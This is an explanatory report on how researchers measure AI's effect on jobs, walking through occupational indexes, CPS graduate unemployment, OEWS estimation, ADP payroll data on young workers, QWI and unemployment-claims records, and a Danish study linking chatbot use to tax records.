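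The Budget Lab also ran two tests that are more informative about AI than the index, which rises whenever the mix of occupations changes, even if the cause is an aging population that needs more nurses. It sorted occupations by exposure to AI and found that the shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs had stayed steady. It then looked at unemployed people's former occupations and found no trend toward more exposed ones.

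The Budget Lab's update of October 14, 2026 also found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the occupational mix did not clearly follow AI's arrival in workplaces either. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found much the same in CPS data, where the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth.

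The index cannot detect a shift from young to older workers within an occupation, because it uses only each occupation's total. Suppose programmers in the three-occupation economy remain 20% of all workers, but young programmers fall from 5% to 2% while older ones rise from 15% to 18%. The index is zero even though employers have cut the number of young programmers by 60%. It would also be zero if every occupation shrank by the same percentage.

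The index would rise by only about 0.1 points if all young software developers in the US lost their jobs, because they make up about 0.1% of employment. If an occupation with a million workers lost half of them, the index would rise by about 0.3 points. Sampling error can easily hide changes this small. It also tends to push the index up, because the formula ignores the direction of change, so chance rises and falls in occupations' shares add up instead of canceling out.

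The Budget Lab's researchers acknowledge that their method would detect large disruptions to employment but might miss small ones. They consider their results compatible with evidence that AI is hurting some workers early in their careers.

### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer in school. Defining the group by age and education avoids the need to measure a single occupation and includes graduates who have never had a job.

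Fairlie and Wu compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, with the same months of the previous four years. A comparison with the preceding winter would show a rise even if AI had no effect, because in earlier years unemployment among recent graduates was nearly two percentage points higher in these months than in the rest of the year. They use four years rather than one because the pandemic makes any single base year unreliable and because researchers disagree about when AI use at work became widespread.

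The study then used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. It compared young college graduates with older graduates, who do similar kinds of work but are not new to the job market, and with young people without degrees, who are the same age but tend to work in different occupations. If AI also reduced demand for older graduates, the first comparison would understate the harm. Young people without degrees could face problems of their own, such as a slump in restaurants or construction, which would make young graduates look better off by comparison.

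Unemployment among recent graduates followed its usual pattern in the summer of 2026, rising in June and then starting to fall. It did not jump relative to earlier summers or rise significantly relative to either comparison group.

The official unemployment rate leaves out people who have not looked for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu therefore added graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively searching. Including them made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

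One analysis of graduates by occupation found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more widely available. Many jobs that people can do remotely are also exposed to AI, so researchers who looked only at exposure could mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI. The Current Population Survey has no occupation for graduates who have never worked, so any analysis by occupation is least informative about first-time job seekers.

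Unemployment among these graduates may have risen even if the survey shows no significant increase. If about four million of them are in the labor force, the monthly sample includes roughly 1,200. With 8% unemployed, the 90% margin of error for a single month would be about 1.3 percentage points. Pooling three summer months narrows the margin, but by less than three separate samples would, because most households answer more than once.

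Unemployment figures also don't count graduates who settle for other work, and those who go to graduate school because they have no job offer drop out of the study's sample. Fairlie and Wu present their results as descriptive of recent patterns and make no strong claim about what AI caused.

### How the OEWS combines three years of answers

In the OEWS, BLS asks employers how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. *Model-based estimates for the Occupational Employment Statistics program* (Dey, Piccone and Miller, 2019) describes the design, using the program's name at the time. BLS surveys a panel of about 200,000 workplaces every May and another every November, and each yearly estimate combines the latest six panels, or about 1.2 million workplaces. This is enough to count small occupations, even within a state or city.

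Combining six panels into one estimate makes sudden changes appear gradual. Suppose employment in an occupation falls by 20% in a single month, a year before the date of a May estimate, and then stays at the new level. With equal weights, each panel contributes one-sixth of the estimate. The two newest panels were collected after the fall, so they lower the estimate by two-sixths of 20%, or about 7%. The third-newest panel dates from the month of the fall. If its answers also reflect the fall, the estimate drops by three-sixths of 20%, or 10%. A reader would therefore see a decline of 7% to 10% when the true decline was 20%.

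Since May 2021, BLS has used a different method, which gives more weight to recent answers. It works as follows:

1. BLS starts with a near-complete list of workplaces, including each one's current employment, industry and location.
2. If a workplace answered in one of the six panels and has not changed much since, BLS uses its own reported mix of occupations.
3. For every other workplace, BLS finds up to ten similar ones that did answer. It gives more weight to those closest in size, industry and location, and to those that answered recently. An answer from the oldest panel gets one-sixth of the weight of a current one.
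4. It averages their mixes of occupations and applies the result to the workplace's current employment.

In a test on the May 2016 data, the newest panel supplied 29% of estimated employment and the oldest 7%. The table applies those shares to the hypothetical 20% fall. The lower figure in each range assumes that the panel from the month of the fall does not reflect the fall, and the higher figure assumes that it does.

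| Time since the 20% fall | Decline shown with equal weights | Decline shown with the 2016 test's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7–10% | 10–14% |
| 2 years | 13–17% | 17–19% |
| 3 years | 20% | 20% |

Recent survey answers now count for more, but the delay remains. This delay also makes one sudden loss of jobs look like a gradual decline over several years, which a reader could mistake for the steady spread of a technology.

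The delay mostly affects the mix of occupations within workplaces. Total employment at each workplace comes from current unemployment insurance tax filings, so if an entire industry shrinks, the estimates for its occupations shrink too. But if a bank replaces clerks with the same number of software engineers, only a new survey response can reveal the change. The largest employers usually take part only once every three years, according to BLS's archived *Frequently Asked Questions* about the program.

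Estimating a workplace's staff from similar workplaces can also hide job cuts by companies that adopt AI early. If such a company cuts its customer service staff but does not take part in the survey, BLS will assign it the average mix of jobs at similar companies, which may not have adopted AI yet. In the 2016 test, BLS estimated about 95 million of 137 million jobs this way.

Dey and colleagues, who worked at BLS, describe the difficulty of comparing one year with the next as a well-known drawback of the three-year design. The new method improved accuracy in their tests, but BLS didn't change how it draws the sample when it introduced the method, so consecutive yearly estimates still share four of their six panels.

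Comparing the original estimates from before 2021 with later ones also mixes two estimation methods. BLS's *New estimation methodology* reports that the agency recalculated its 2015 to 2020 estimates with the new method and published them as research estimates. A comparison of 2019 with 2023 should use those. California EDD's *OEWS Wages*, a guide from the state's employment department, warns that changes in occupation codes can also make years hard to compare.

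Estimates three years apart share no panels, so they are better for measuring change than estimates closer together. On this schedule, the May 2025 estimate is the first whose panels all date from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, or later.

### The vanishing computer programmers

In March 2025, several news outlets reported that computer programming jobs were disappearing. Fortune (2025), citing a Washington Post analysis of CPS data, wrote that programmer employment had dropped to its lowest level since 1980. Employment had been above 300,000 in 1980 and peaked at more than 700,000 in the early 2000s before falling to about half that peak. Vice reported a loss of 27.5% in two years and explained it under a heading about chatbots taking programmers' jobs.

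The figures in the headlines cover only the narrow occupation code for computer programmers. Desmond explains in *Programmers Are Either Disappearing, or Being Called Something Else* that, in the government's classification, programmers write code to someone else's specifications, while software developers work out what clients need and design the solution. Many employers and workers use the two titles interchangeably. In 2024, the CPS counted 334,000 programmers and 2,077,000 software developers, so programmers made up about one in seven of the two groups combined.

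The number of programmers fell by 27.5% over two years, while the number of developers fell by only 0.3%. If those declines ended at the 2024 employment levels, the two occupations together lost about 133,000 of their 2.54 million workers, or 5%. That is a substantial share of the people who write software, but far less than the 27.5% lost among programmers alone.

The comparison with 1980 is even less informative. The classification used then had no separate code for software developers, so someone counted as a programmer might be counted as a developer today. Most of the decline from the peak also occurred before ChatGPT existed.

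Sampling error is unlikely to explain the recent 27.5% drop in programmers. The monthly sample includes about 100 programmers, and an annual average has a standard error of roughly 5%, so fewer people probably do fit the programmer code. But some may have kept similar work under a new title. If an employer renames its programmers "software engineers", they can move to the developer code without anyone losing a job. This would also raise the dissimilarity index, which measures changes in the mix of occupations, but moving 127,000 people from one code to the other adds less than 0.1 points.

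Combining the two occupational codes can also hide a real effect. Programmers do more of the routine coding that AI systems handle well, and they typically earn less ($99,700, compared with $132,270 for developers, according to Slashdot). If AI displaced only the people who code to specifications, the job losses would show up first in the narrower occupational code, and adding two million developers would dilute them. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution thought the rise in unemployment among programmers looked at least partly like an early effect of AI. Other economists pointed to high interest rates and the technology industry's contraction after the pandemic.

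Following the same people over time would help distinguish a changed job title from a lost job. The CPS allows this for households that stay in the sample, but it includes only about 100 programmers a month, six of them aged 20 to 24, which is too few to settle the question.

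## What private payroll records can detect

Payroll companies have data on far more young workers than the Current Population Survey (CPS) does. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the CPS's monthly sample includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, fewer than the 55 estimated above. The paper uses records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and covers roughly 300,000 workers of that age across all occupations.

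### What a payroll company records

ADP runs payroll for more than 26 million people at over 500,000 employers, or about one US worker in six. Its records show who is on each client's payroll, their pay, their year of birth and, for about 70% of workers, their job title. ADP's researchers match more than 7,000 standardized titles to official occupation codes. The records are available within weeks and do not depend on survey responses.

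Private payroll records leave out self-employed people and everyone whose employer is not a client of the payroll provider. If a client switches to another provider, all its jobs disappear from the data even though nobody has lost one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who use ADP's records, count a separation when someone is on a firm's payroll one month and gone the next. They have no information on why people leave, so they can't distinguish layoffs from resignations or retirements. They also can't tell which employers use AI, because ADP hides its clients' identities and the records therefore can't be linked to other data on AI use.

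### How ADP's clients differ from other employers

ADP's data are a convenience sample because they cover only employers that bought its service. In *How representative is ADP employment data?*, Brynjolfsson compares them with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), the near-complete official count. Manufacturers make up 9% of ADP's payroll accounts but only 3.5% of US workplaces. Employers with fewer than 50 people account for 32% of ADP's workers, compared with 44% in the official count. ADP's clients also tend to grow faster than other firms, perhaps because more profitable firms are more likely to outsource their payroll.

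ADP corrects for these differences in its monthly national jobs report, which Brynjolfsson helps to produce. It adjusts the weights and growth rates to match the official count by industry, state and employer size. After revisions, the report's estimate of job growth in the first half of 2025 was within 14,000 jobs of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimate. But that agreement is little evidence of the accuracy of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, because the paper uses only part of ADP's data and does not make the same corrections.

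### The balanced sample and the exposure groups

The study follows firms that appear in ADP's records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without this restriction, a change in ADP's client list could look like a change in employment. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month and very few firms with fewer than ten employees.

Limiting the sample to firms that survived for more than five years makes employment growth look stronger. Employment in these firms rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% rise in the official payroll count. When the researchers include firms that joined or left ADP, employment falls 3.7%. Neither version is a good measure of total US employment. Comparing exposed with less exposed workers is safer, because a bias that raises growth equally in both groups cancels out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar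 gap between more and less exposed young workers with either set of firms.

The paper sorts occupations into five groups by the GPT-4-rated version of the 2023 exposure scores. The least exposed fifth includes housekeepers, plumbers and warehouse laborers, and the most exposed fifth includes software developers and customer service representatives.

Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers. The researchers fill these gaps with the same worker's most recent title or, if there is none, the next one. With this method, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12%. It fell by 8% when the researchers left the gaps unfilled and by 7% when they used only earlier titles. The decline may be larger with the first method because later records can fill gaps in 2022 but not in June 2026, which would make employment appear to fall. This would affect less exposed workers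 too, so the difference between the groups may be less sensitive to the method than the decline is.

### The six facts

The August 2026 revision reports six findings for the period since November 2022:

1. There is no sign of widespread job displacement. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.
2. Young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
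3. The gap is widening. It was 15% in July 2025.
4. The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was no smaller in the most exposed ones.
5. The declines occur mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.
6. Base pay has diverged much less than employment.

Either a general slowdown or displacement by AI could explain the finding about hiring. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A hiring freeze across the economy would therefore shrink the youngest group in those jobs first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed jobs by more than such a freeze would explain. They also find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations with few graduates, where workers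 start at more similar ages.

The study's fifth finding uses data on whether people delegate tasks to Claude or work through them with it. The study estimates the effects of delegation, collaboration and total use together. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in delegation is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower, and the estimate shrinks steadily with age. Collaboration has no clear relationship with young people's employment. This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is replacing workers, though the usage data cover only one AI company's customers.

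The pay data leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Employers could have cut these without changing the base pay that the study measures.

### How to read the 19%

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while employment of the same age group in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. The headline figure compares the two:

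gap = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 19%

Suppose 1,000 young people worked in the exposed occupations in November 2022 and 890 do now. If employment there had grown as fast as in the other occupations, it would be 1,100. The shortfall is 210 jobs, or 19% of 1,100. It consists of 110 jobs that disappeared and 100 that would have been added, so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell by 11%, and it would be wrong to report the 19% shortfall as the fall.

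Displacement can also enlarge the comparison group. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a restaurant job instead, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so that person adds to the gap twice. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 1.9%, much less than 19%. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of workers this age in November 2022, so an 11% decline there removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, but growth in other occupations replaced most of them. Employment of workers aged 35 to 40 rose by 11% over the same period.

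### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not a series

Successive versions of the study had headline figures of 13%, 16% and 19%. The first two come from a regression that controls for changes affecting a whole firm, while the 19% has no controls, so the three figures don't show a steadily growing effect.

To see what the controls do, suppose a software company loses customers and cuts every type of job by 20%, while a warehouse company grows by 10%. Most of the software company's workers are in exposed occupations, so exposed employment falls relative to other employment even if neither company uses AI. The regression avoids this by comparing exposure groups within the same firm:

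log of expected employment = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + exposure effect

The firm-and-group effect accounts for how many people a firm usually employs in each exposure group. The firm-and-month effect accounts for anything that changes all of a firm's groups equally in a given month. The exposure effect is how much a group has grown or shrunk since November 2022 relative to the least exposed group. In the example, the 20% cut is counted in the firm-and-month effect, and the exposure effect is zero.

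These controls cannot remove a shock that hits exposed occupations in every firm, and they may remove part of AI's effect. If a company cuts staff in all occupations because it lost customers to a rival that uses AI, the regression treats the whole cut as a firm-wide change.

Using data through September 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that employment in the most exposed group fell relative to the least exposed. The decline is 16% in the abstract and 15 log points in the text. A decline of 15 log points equals 14%, because e^−0.15 is about 0.86. The 16% seems to be the same estimate expressed as the least exposed group's rise relative to the most exposed, because e^0.15 is about 1.16.

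The table separates the raw gap, which compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three, from the regression, which compares individual fifths with the least exposed one. The regression shown for August 2026 uses the same rules for including firms as in August 2025.

| Version | Data through | Raw gap | Firm-adjusted, most exposed fifth | Firm-adjusted, second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
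| August 2025 | July 2025 | 15% | −11.7 log points | −10.5 log points |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | – | −15 log points | – |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | −5.3 log points | −12.8 log points |

The raw gap widened, but the firm-adjusted estimate for the most exposed fifth shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance. The researchers had added newer data and improved how they assign occupations, and they found that the firm-adjusted estimates were especially sensitive to these improvements. When they include smaller firms, the decline for the most exposed fifth is 6.8 log points and statistically significant.

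The estimate for the second most exposed fifth is more stable than the one for the most exposed fifth, and is now larger. If employment fell in proportion to exposure, the most exposed fifth would be expected to have the larger estimate, though the exposure scores are rough. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

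### Education and earlier trends

Controlling for education weakens the result more than any other control the researchers tried, including those for interest rates and remote work. In the sample of firms observed since 2018, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20-point shortfall to a 1-point advantage. In the larger sample that starts in 2021, the same control reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, and it is no longer statistically significant.

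Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this control may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at applying the written knowledge that colleges teach. If so, the larger estimate is closer to the truth. The smaller estimate is closer if something else hurt young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their education. This is hard to settle with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. In occupations where most workers are graduates, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences by exposure. In occupations with few graduates, young people's employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, so education cannot explain the whole pattern.

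Employment in more and less exposed occupations was also diverging before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of a pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that relative employment had returned to about its earlier level by November 2022 and then kept falling for more than three years, which the end of a boom would not explain.

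The timing of the decline is still hard to explain by AI alone. Iscenko and Millet (2026) note that nearly half of the employment decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find that with firm-wide controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier losses at least partly to other causes. The 19% gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes those earlier losses.

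### The smaller gap in national data

The American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly Census Bureau household survey, is much larger than the CPS and can provide a national check on ADP's data through 2024. In ADP's data, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the ACS, it grew only 2.2 points less (95% confidence interval: 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more).

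The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 23 points in ADP's data and 21 points in the ACS. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the most exposed young workers did 7 points worse than the least exposed in ADP's data but 25 points better in the ACS.

In ADP's sample, 34% of young workers are in professional services, information and finance, compared with 22% in the ACS, but this explains little of the difference between the two sources' gaps. Weighting ADP's industry-level gaps by the ACS's industry shares lowers the overall gap only from about 13 points to 11. Some of the remaining difference may come from changes in the ACS's population weights. Without weights, the ACS gap is 4.7 points, still far smaller than ADP's.

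Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the gap's size appears specific to their sample, but that its direction matches national data, including Tucker's analysis of government employment records. They also warn that jobs may have moved to firms outside the sample. If young programmers increasingly work for start-ups, ADP's long-standing clients could lose them even if total demand for young programmers has not fallen.

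Among ADP's long-standing clients, the estimate without controls supports the claim that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by at least 10% relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimated difference is 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 25 points. For the country as a whole, the weighted ACS data suggest a much smaller decline through 2024. They can't rule out a larger decline since then, and the gap in ADP's data grew from 13 points in 2024 to about 20 points in mid-2026. Even in ADP's sample, the data establish that the gap exists but not that AI caused it.

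### The monthly dashboard

The researchers' institute, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates the main results every month. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes a sample of 25,000 firms that had 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. The sample includes firms with five years of continuous records, and that five-year window moves forward each month, so the set of firms changes slightly between updates. A small revision may therefore reflect different firms rather than a change in hiring.

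The dashboard's figures by gender suggest that the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations has recently been growing more slowly. Since November 2022, employment of women aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth of occupations and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update. Over the latest year, it fell slightly faster in the most exposed fifth, by 5.4%, but it also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed. The difference in growth therefore shrank from 5.8 percentage points a year to 1.8. For men, it shrank from 5.2 points to 4.2. The least exposed fifth contains only 6.4% of the sample's workers, so one year's change there may be partly noise.

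## What tax and unemployment insurance records can detect

ADP's sample doesn't show whether young people's employment in work exposed to AI has fallen nationwide. Tax records can help answer this because nearly every US employer must report its workers' pay to a state government, which uses the reports to run unemployment insurance. Denmark's tax records are more detailed, and two economists have linked them to surveys of who uses AI.

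### How payroll filings become the QWI

Every quarter, employers send their state a list of the people they paid and what each earned. As Beech describes, the states pass these lists to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to link each person's records across employers and adds details such as age. The bureau publishes tables based on these records as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI).

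The Census Bureau compares each employer's list from one quarter to the next, counting people who appear as hires and people who drop off as separations. If a bank stops paying a 23-year-old and a restaurant starts, the QWI show a separation in finance and a hire in restaurants. If no other employer starts paying that person, they may be unemployed, self-employed or in graduate school, and the records can't show which. The records also don't include the reason for a separation.

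Unemployment insurance filings covered 97.2% of employees on nonfarm payrolls in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which are based on these filings, leave out federal employees and, like ADP's records, the self-employed. But they have almost none of the sampling error that is the main obstacle to studying young workers with the Current Population Survey (CPS).

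However, the QWI tables appear four to six months after the quarter they describe, and studies take longer. The main QWI study of AI and young workers came out in April 2026 with data through June 2025.

The tables also record each employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, although a growing number of states now collect job titles. The U.S. Census Bureau limits the national version to private employers and broad sectors, so researchers who need narrower industries have to use the state tables.

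### Using industry in place of occupation

When records don't list workers' occupations, researchers can score an industry by the average AI exposure of its jobs. This introduces two errors in opposite directions.

Comparing industries instead of occupations, like using outdated exposure scores, makes a real effect look smaller. Every industry mixes exposed and unexposed jobs. If AI cuts young people's employment in exposed occupations by 10% everywhere, and these occupations make up 70% of young people's jobs in one industry and 30% in another, their employment falls by 7% in the first industry and 3% in the second, a difference of only 4 percentage points.

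The other error can create an effect where there is none. If high interest rates force software publishers to shrink, their receptionists and event planners lose jobs along with their programmers, and all of these count as losses in an exposed industry. Researchers with ADP's data can remove such a shock by comparing occupations within one firm, but those using the QWI can only compare young workers with older ones in the same industry.

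In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) sorted combinations of industry and state into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed fifth, their employment fell by a regression-adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but Tucker found that within most sectors, higher exposure went with lower employment and fewer hires of young workers.

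Reduced hiring was the main cause of the decline. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of hires may not have. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 young people and hires 200 each quarter, a rate of 20%. If employment falls by 12% to 880, the industry can return to a 20% rate with only 176 hires a quarter, 24 fewer than before.

Tucker's estimates are consistent with an immediate fall in hiring after ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks, so an immediate fall suggests either that employers hired less because they expected AI to do more later, or that something else changed at about the same time.

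Tucker also ran a triple-difference test, which compares how the gap between young and older workers changed in exposed industries with how it changed in less exposed ones. The test gave some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Possible reasons include the growth of remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations. But job gains among young workers, and hires of young workers to replace someone who left, did drop abruptly when ChatGPT came out, relative to older workers in the same industries.

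Interest rates probably explain only part of the decline. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy through 2023 could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative employment losses by mid-2025. That would be at most 3 percentage points of the 12% decline.

### Using college majors in place of occupation

A graduate's field of study can also stand in for occupation. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scores each major by the jobs its recent graduates held before AI chatbots became common. If 60% of a major's graduates entered occupations scored 0.7 and 40% entered occupations scored 0.2, the major would score 0.50. The study then follows employment and earnings in the Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes data, which the Census Bureau creates by linking college records to wage records.

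An important advantage of majors over occupations is that they are fixed before the job search begins. A computer science graduate who takes a restaurant job still counts as a computer science graduate, but in a study of occupations would count toward the comparison group. Graduates who don't find work also remain in the data.

*Graduating into Disruption*, which the Census Bureau published in September 2026, reports that initial employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Wage records usually don't include hours, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in earnings comes from lower hourly pay rather than fewer hours.

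A major is still only a rough guide to the work someone would have done. Some economics graduates become financial analysts and others become teachers, but both get the same score. And if a major that leads to exposed jobs becomes more popular, its graduates may have more trouble finding work even though employers want as many as before.

These results can be consistent with Fairlie and Wu's finding that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026. If, for example, the most exposed majors produce a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only 1 point, which the CPS could easily miss.

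### What unemployment claims add

People who apply for unemployment benefits in California choose their previous occupation from a list, so claims records include occupation, which wage records lack. Claims records are also available much sooner. For example, California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) published its October figures on November 12.

*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorted claims by how exposed the person's last job was to AI. It found no evidence of a statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, an increase that was not statistically significant. Even a significant increase would have been ambiguous, because an occupation that employs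 more people usually produces more claims even if the risk of layoff is the same.

Some groups had increases that don't show up in the total. Among people with a bachelor's degree and a highly exposed job, monthly claims rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were about 16,000, still above the November 2022 level. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high relative to the rest of the state.

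Some of the jump to July 2023 was seasonal, and technology companies were laying off people they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' jobs to AI began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release. Hyman and colleagues find it harder to attribute the persistence of high claims into 2026 to the pandemic, but a long slump in the technology industry could also have kept claims high.

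To test whether unemployment claims would reveal layoffs caused by AI, the researchers looked at six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Workers from these employers had been filing around 100 claims a week, and claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, especially among people in highly exposed jobs. After an adjustment for normal turnover, about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. Claims data can therefore detect a large, sudden layoff in exposed occupations, but this test doesn't show that they can distinguish a layoff caused by AI from any other, because the researchers chose the six cases using company statements and media coverage.

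Unemployment insurance claims are least useful for measuring losses among people starting their careers, the group in which other studies find the largest losses. To qualify, a person generally has to have lost a job through no fault of their own and to have earned enough beforehand. A new graduate who can't find a first job hasn't lost one, so they generally can't claim. In the imaginary occupation that shrank by 5% through reduced hiring alone, nobody would have filed a claim.

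| What happens | Wage records | Unemployment claims |
|---|---|---|
| A company lays off a clerk | A separation, without a reason or an occupation | A claim with an occupation, if the clerk qualifies and files |
| A clerk quits and the company does not hire a replacement | A separation with no hire to offset it | Nothing |
| A company stops recruiting graduates | Fewer hires of young people | Nothing |
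| A freelance illustrator loses all clients | Nothing | Usually nothing |

Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in unemployment insurance claims among young people from occupations exposed to AI. They do not regard this as evidence against the studies that found falling employment in this group, because young workers are less likely to qualify for benefits or to know that they can apply. Many older workers don't apply either. Beech cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that in some years most unemployed people did not apply.

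In the tracker's latest figures, for October 2026, the seasonally adjusted three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations was about 49,800, down 1.3% from the month before. When exposure is based on observed use of Claude, the average was 64,500, down 2.0%. California Policy Lab describes the change as within the range of recent fluctuations.

### Linking AI use to pay and employment in Denmark

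None of these US studies includes data on which workers or employers use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has such data for Denmark, from a late 2024 survey of workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Of the 115,000 people invited, about 25,000, from 7,000 workplaces, answered questions about their own use of chatbots and their employer's policy.

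Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly tax records through December 2024, which show the pay, hours and occupation of every employee in the country. Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after November 2022.

Workers who used chatbots with their employers' encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers didn't encourage it. But pay records from before ChatGPT's release show that the gap was already that large. Researchers relying on a survey without those records could have attributed the entire difference to AI.

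After November 2022, chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from non-users'. The confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The estimates are also close to zero for people who use chatbots daily and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%, and news reports and other papers may still cite that figure. Both versions estimate no effect, but the newer one allows for a somewhat larger effect.

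The test for displacement compares the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged employees to use chatbots with those that did not. Total hours changed no differently in the two groups, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%. On its own, this result would reveal little about young workers, because they hold only about 8% of the jobs. A workplace could lose a quarter of its young workers and shrink by just 2%.

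Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also estimated the effect on young workers' share of employment. They could rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point, or about 4% of young people's jobs. The testable claim about entry-level jobs in the US is that they fell by at least 10%. Humlum and Vestergaard would have clearly detected a fall of that size at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to those that did not.

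Denmark has nonetheless had a similar decline to the United States. Between October 2022 and December 2024, young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had the largest fall consistent with the data, this would explain only about 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). Most of the decline must have had another source, though that source could still involve AI if employers stopped hiring because of what they expected the technology to do.

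The study did find one effect. By December 2024, chatbot users had become more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, often moving into better-paid work. This suggests the method can detect effects when they exist. But the survey reached only people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it was well suited to finding people who had moved into these occupations, but not people who had left them. To check for departures, the researchers followed everyone who had worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT was released, wherever they went afterward, and found no difference in their hours.

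The study's comparison could hide some displacement. At workplaces with no policy to promote chatbots, about 41% of workers had still used one at work, and 7% did so every day. The study therefore compares more use with less use, which would make any effect look smaller.

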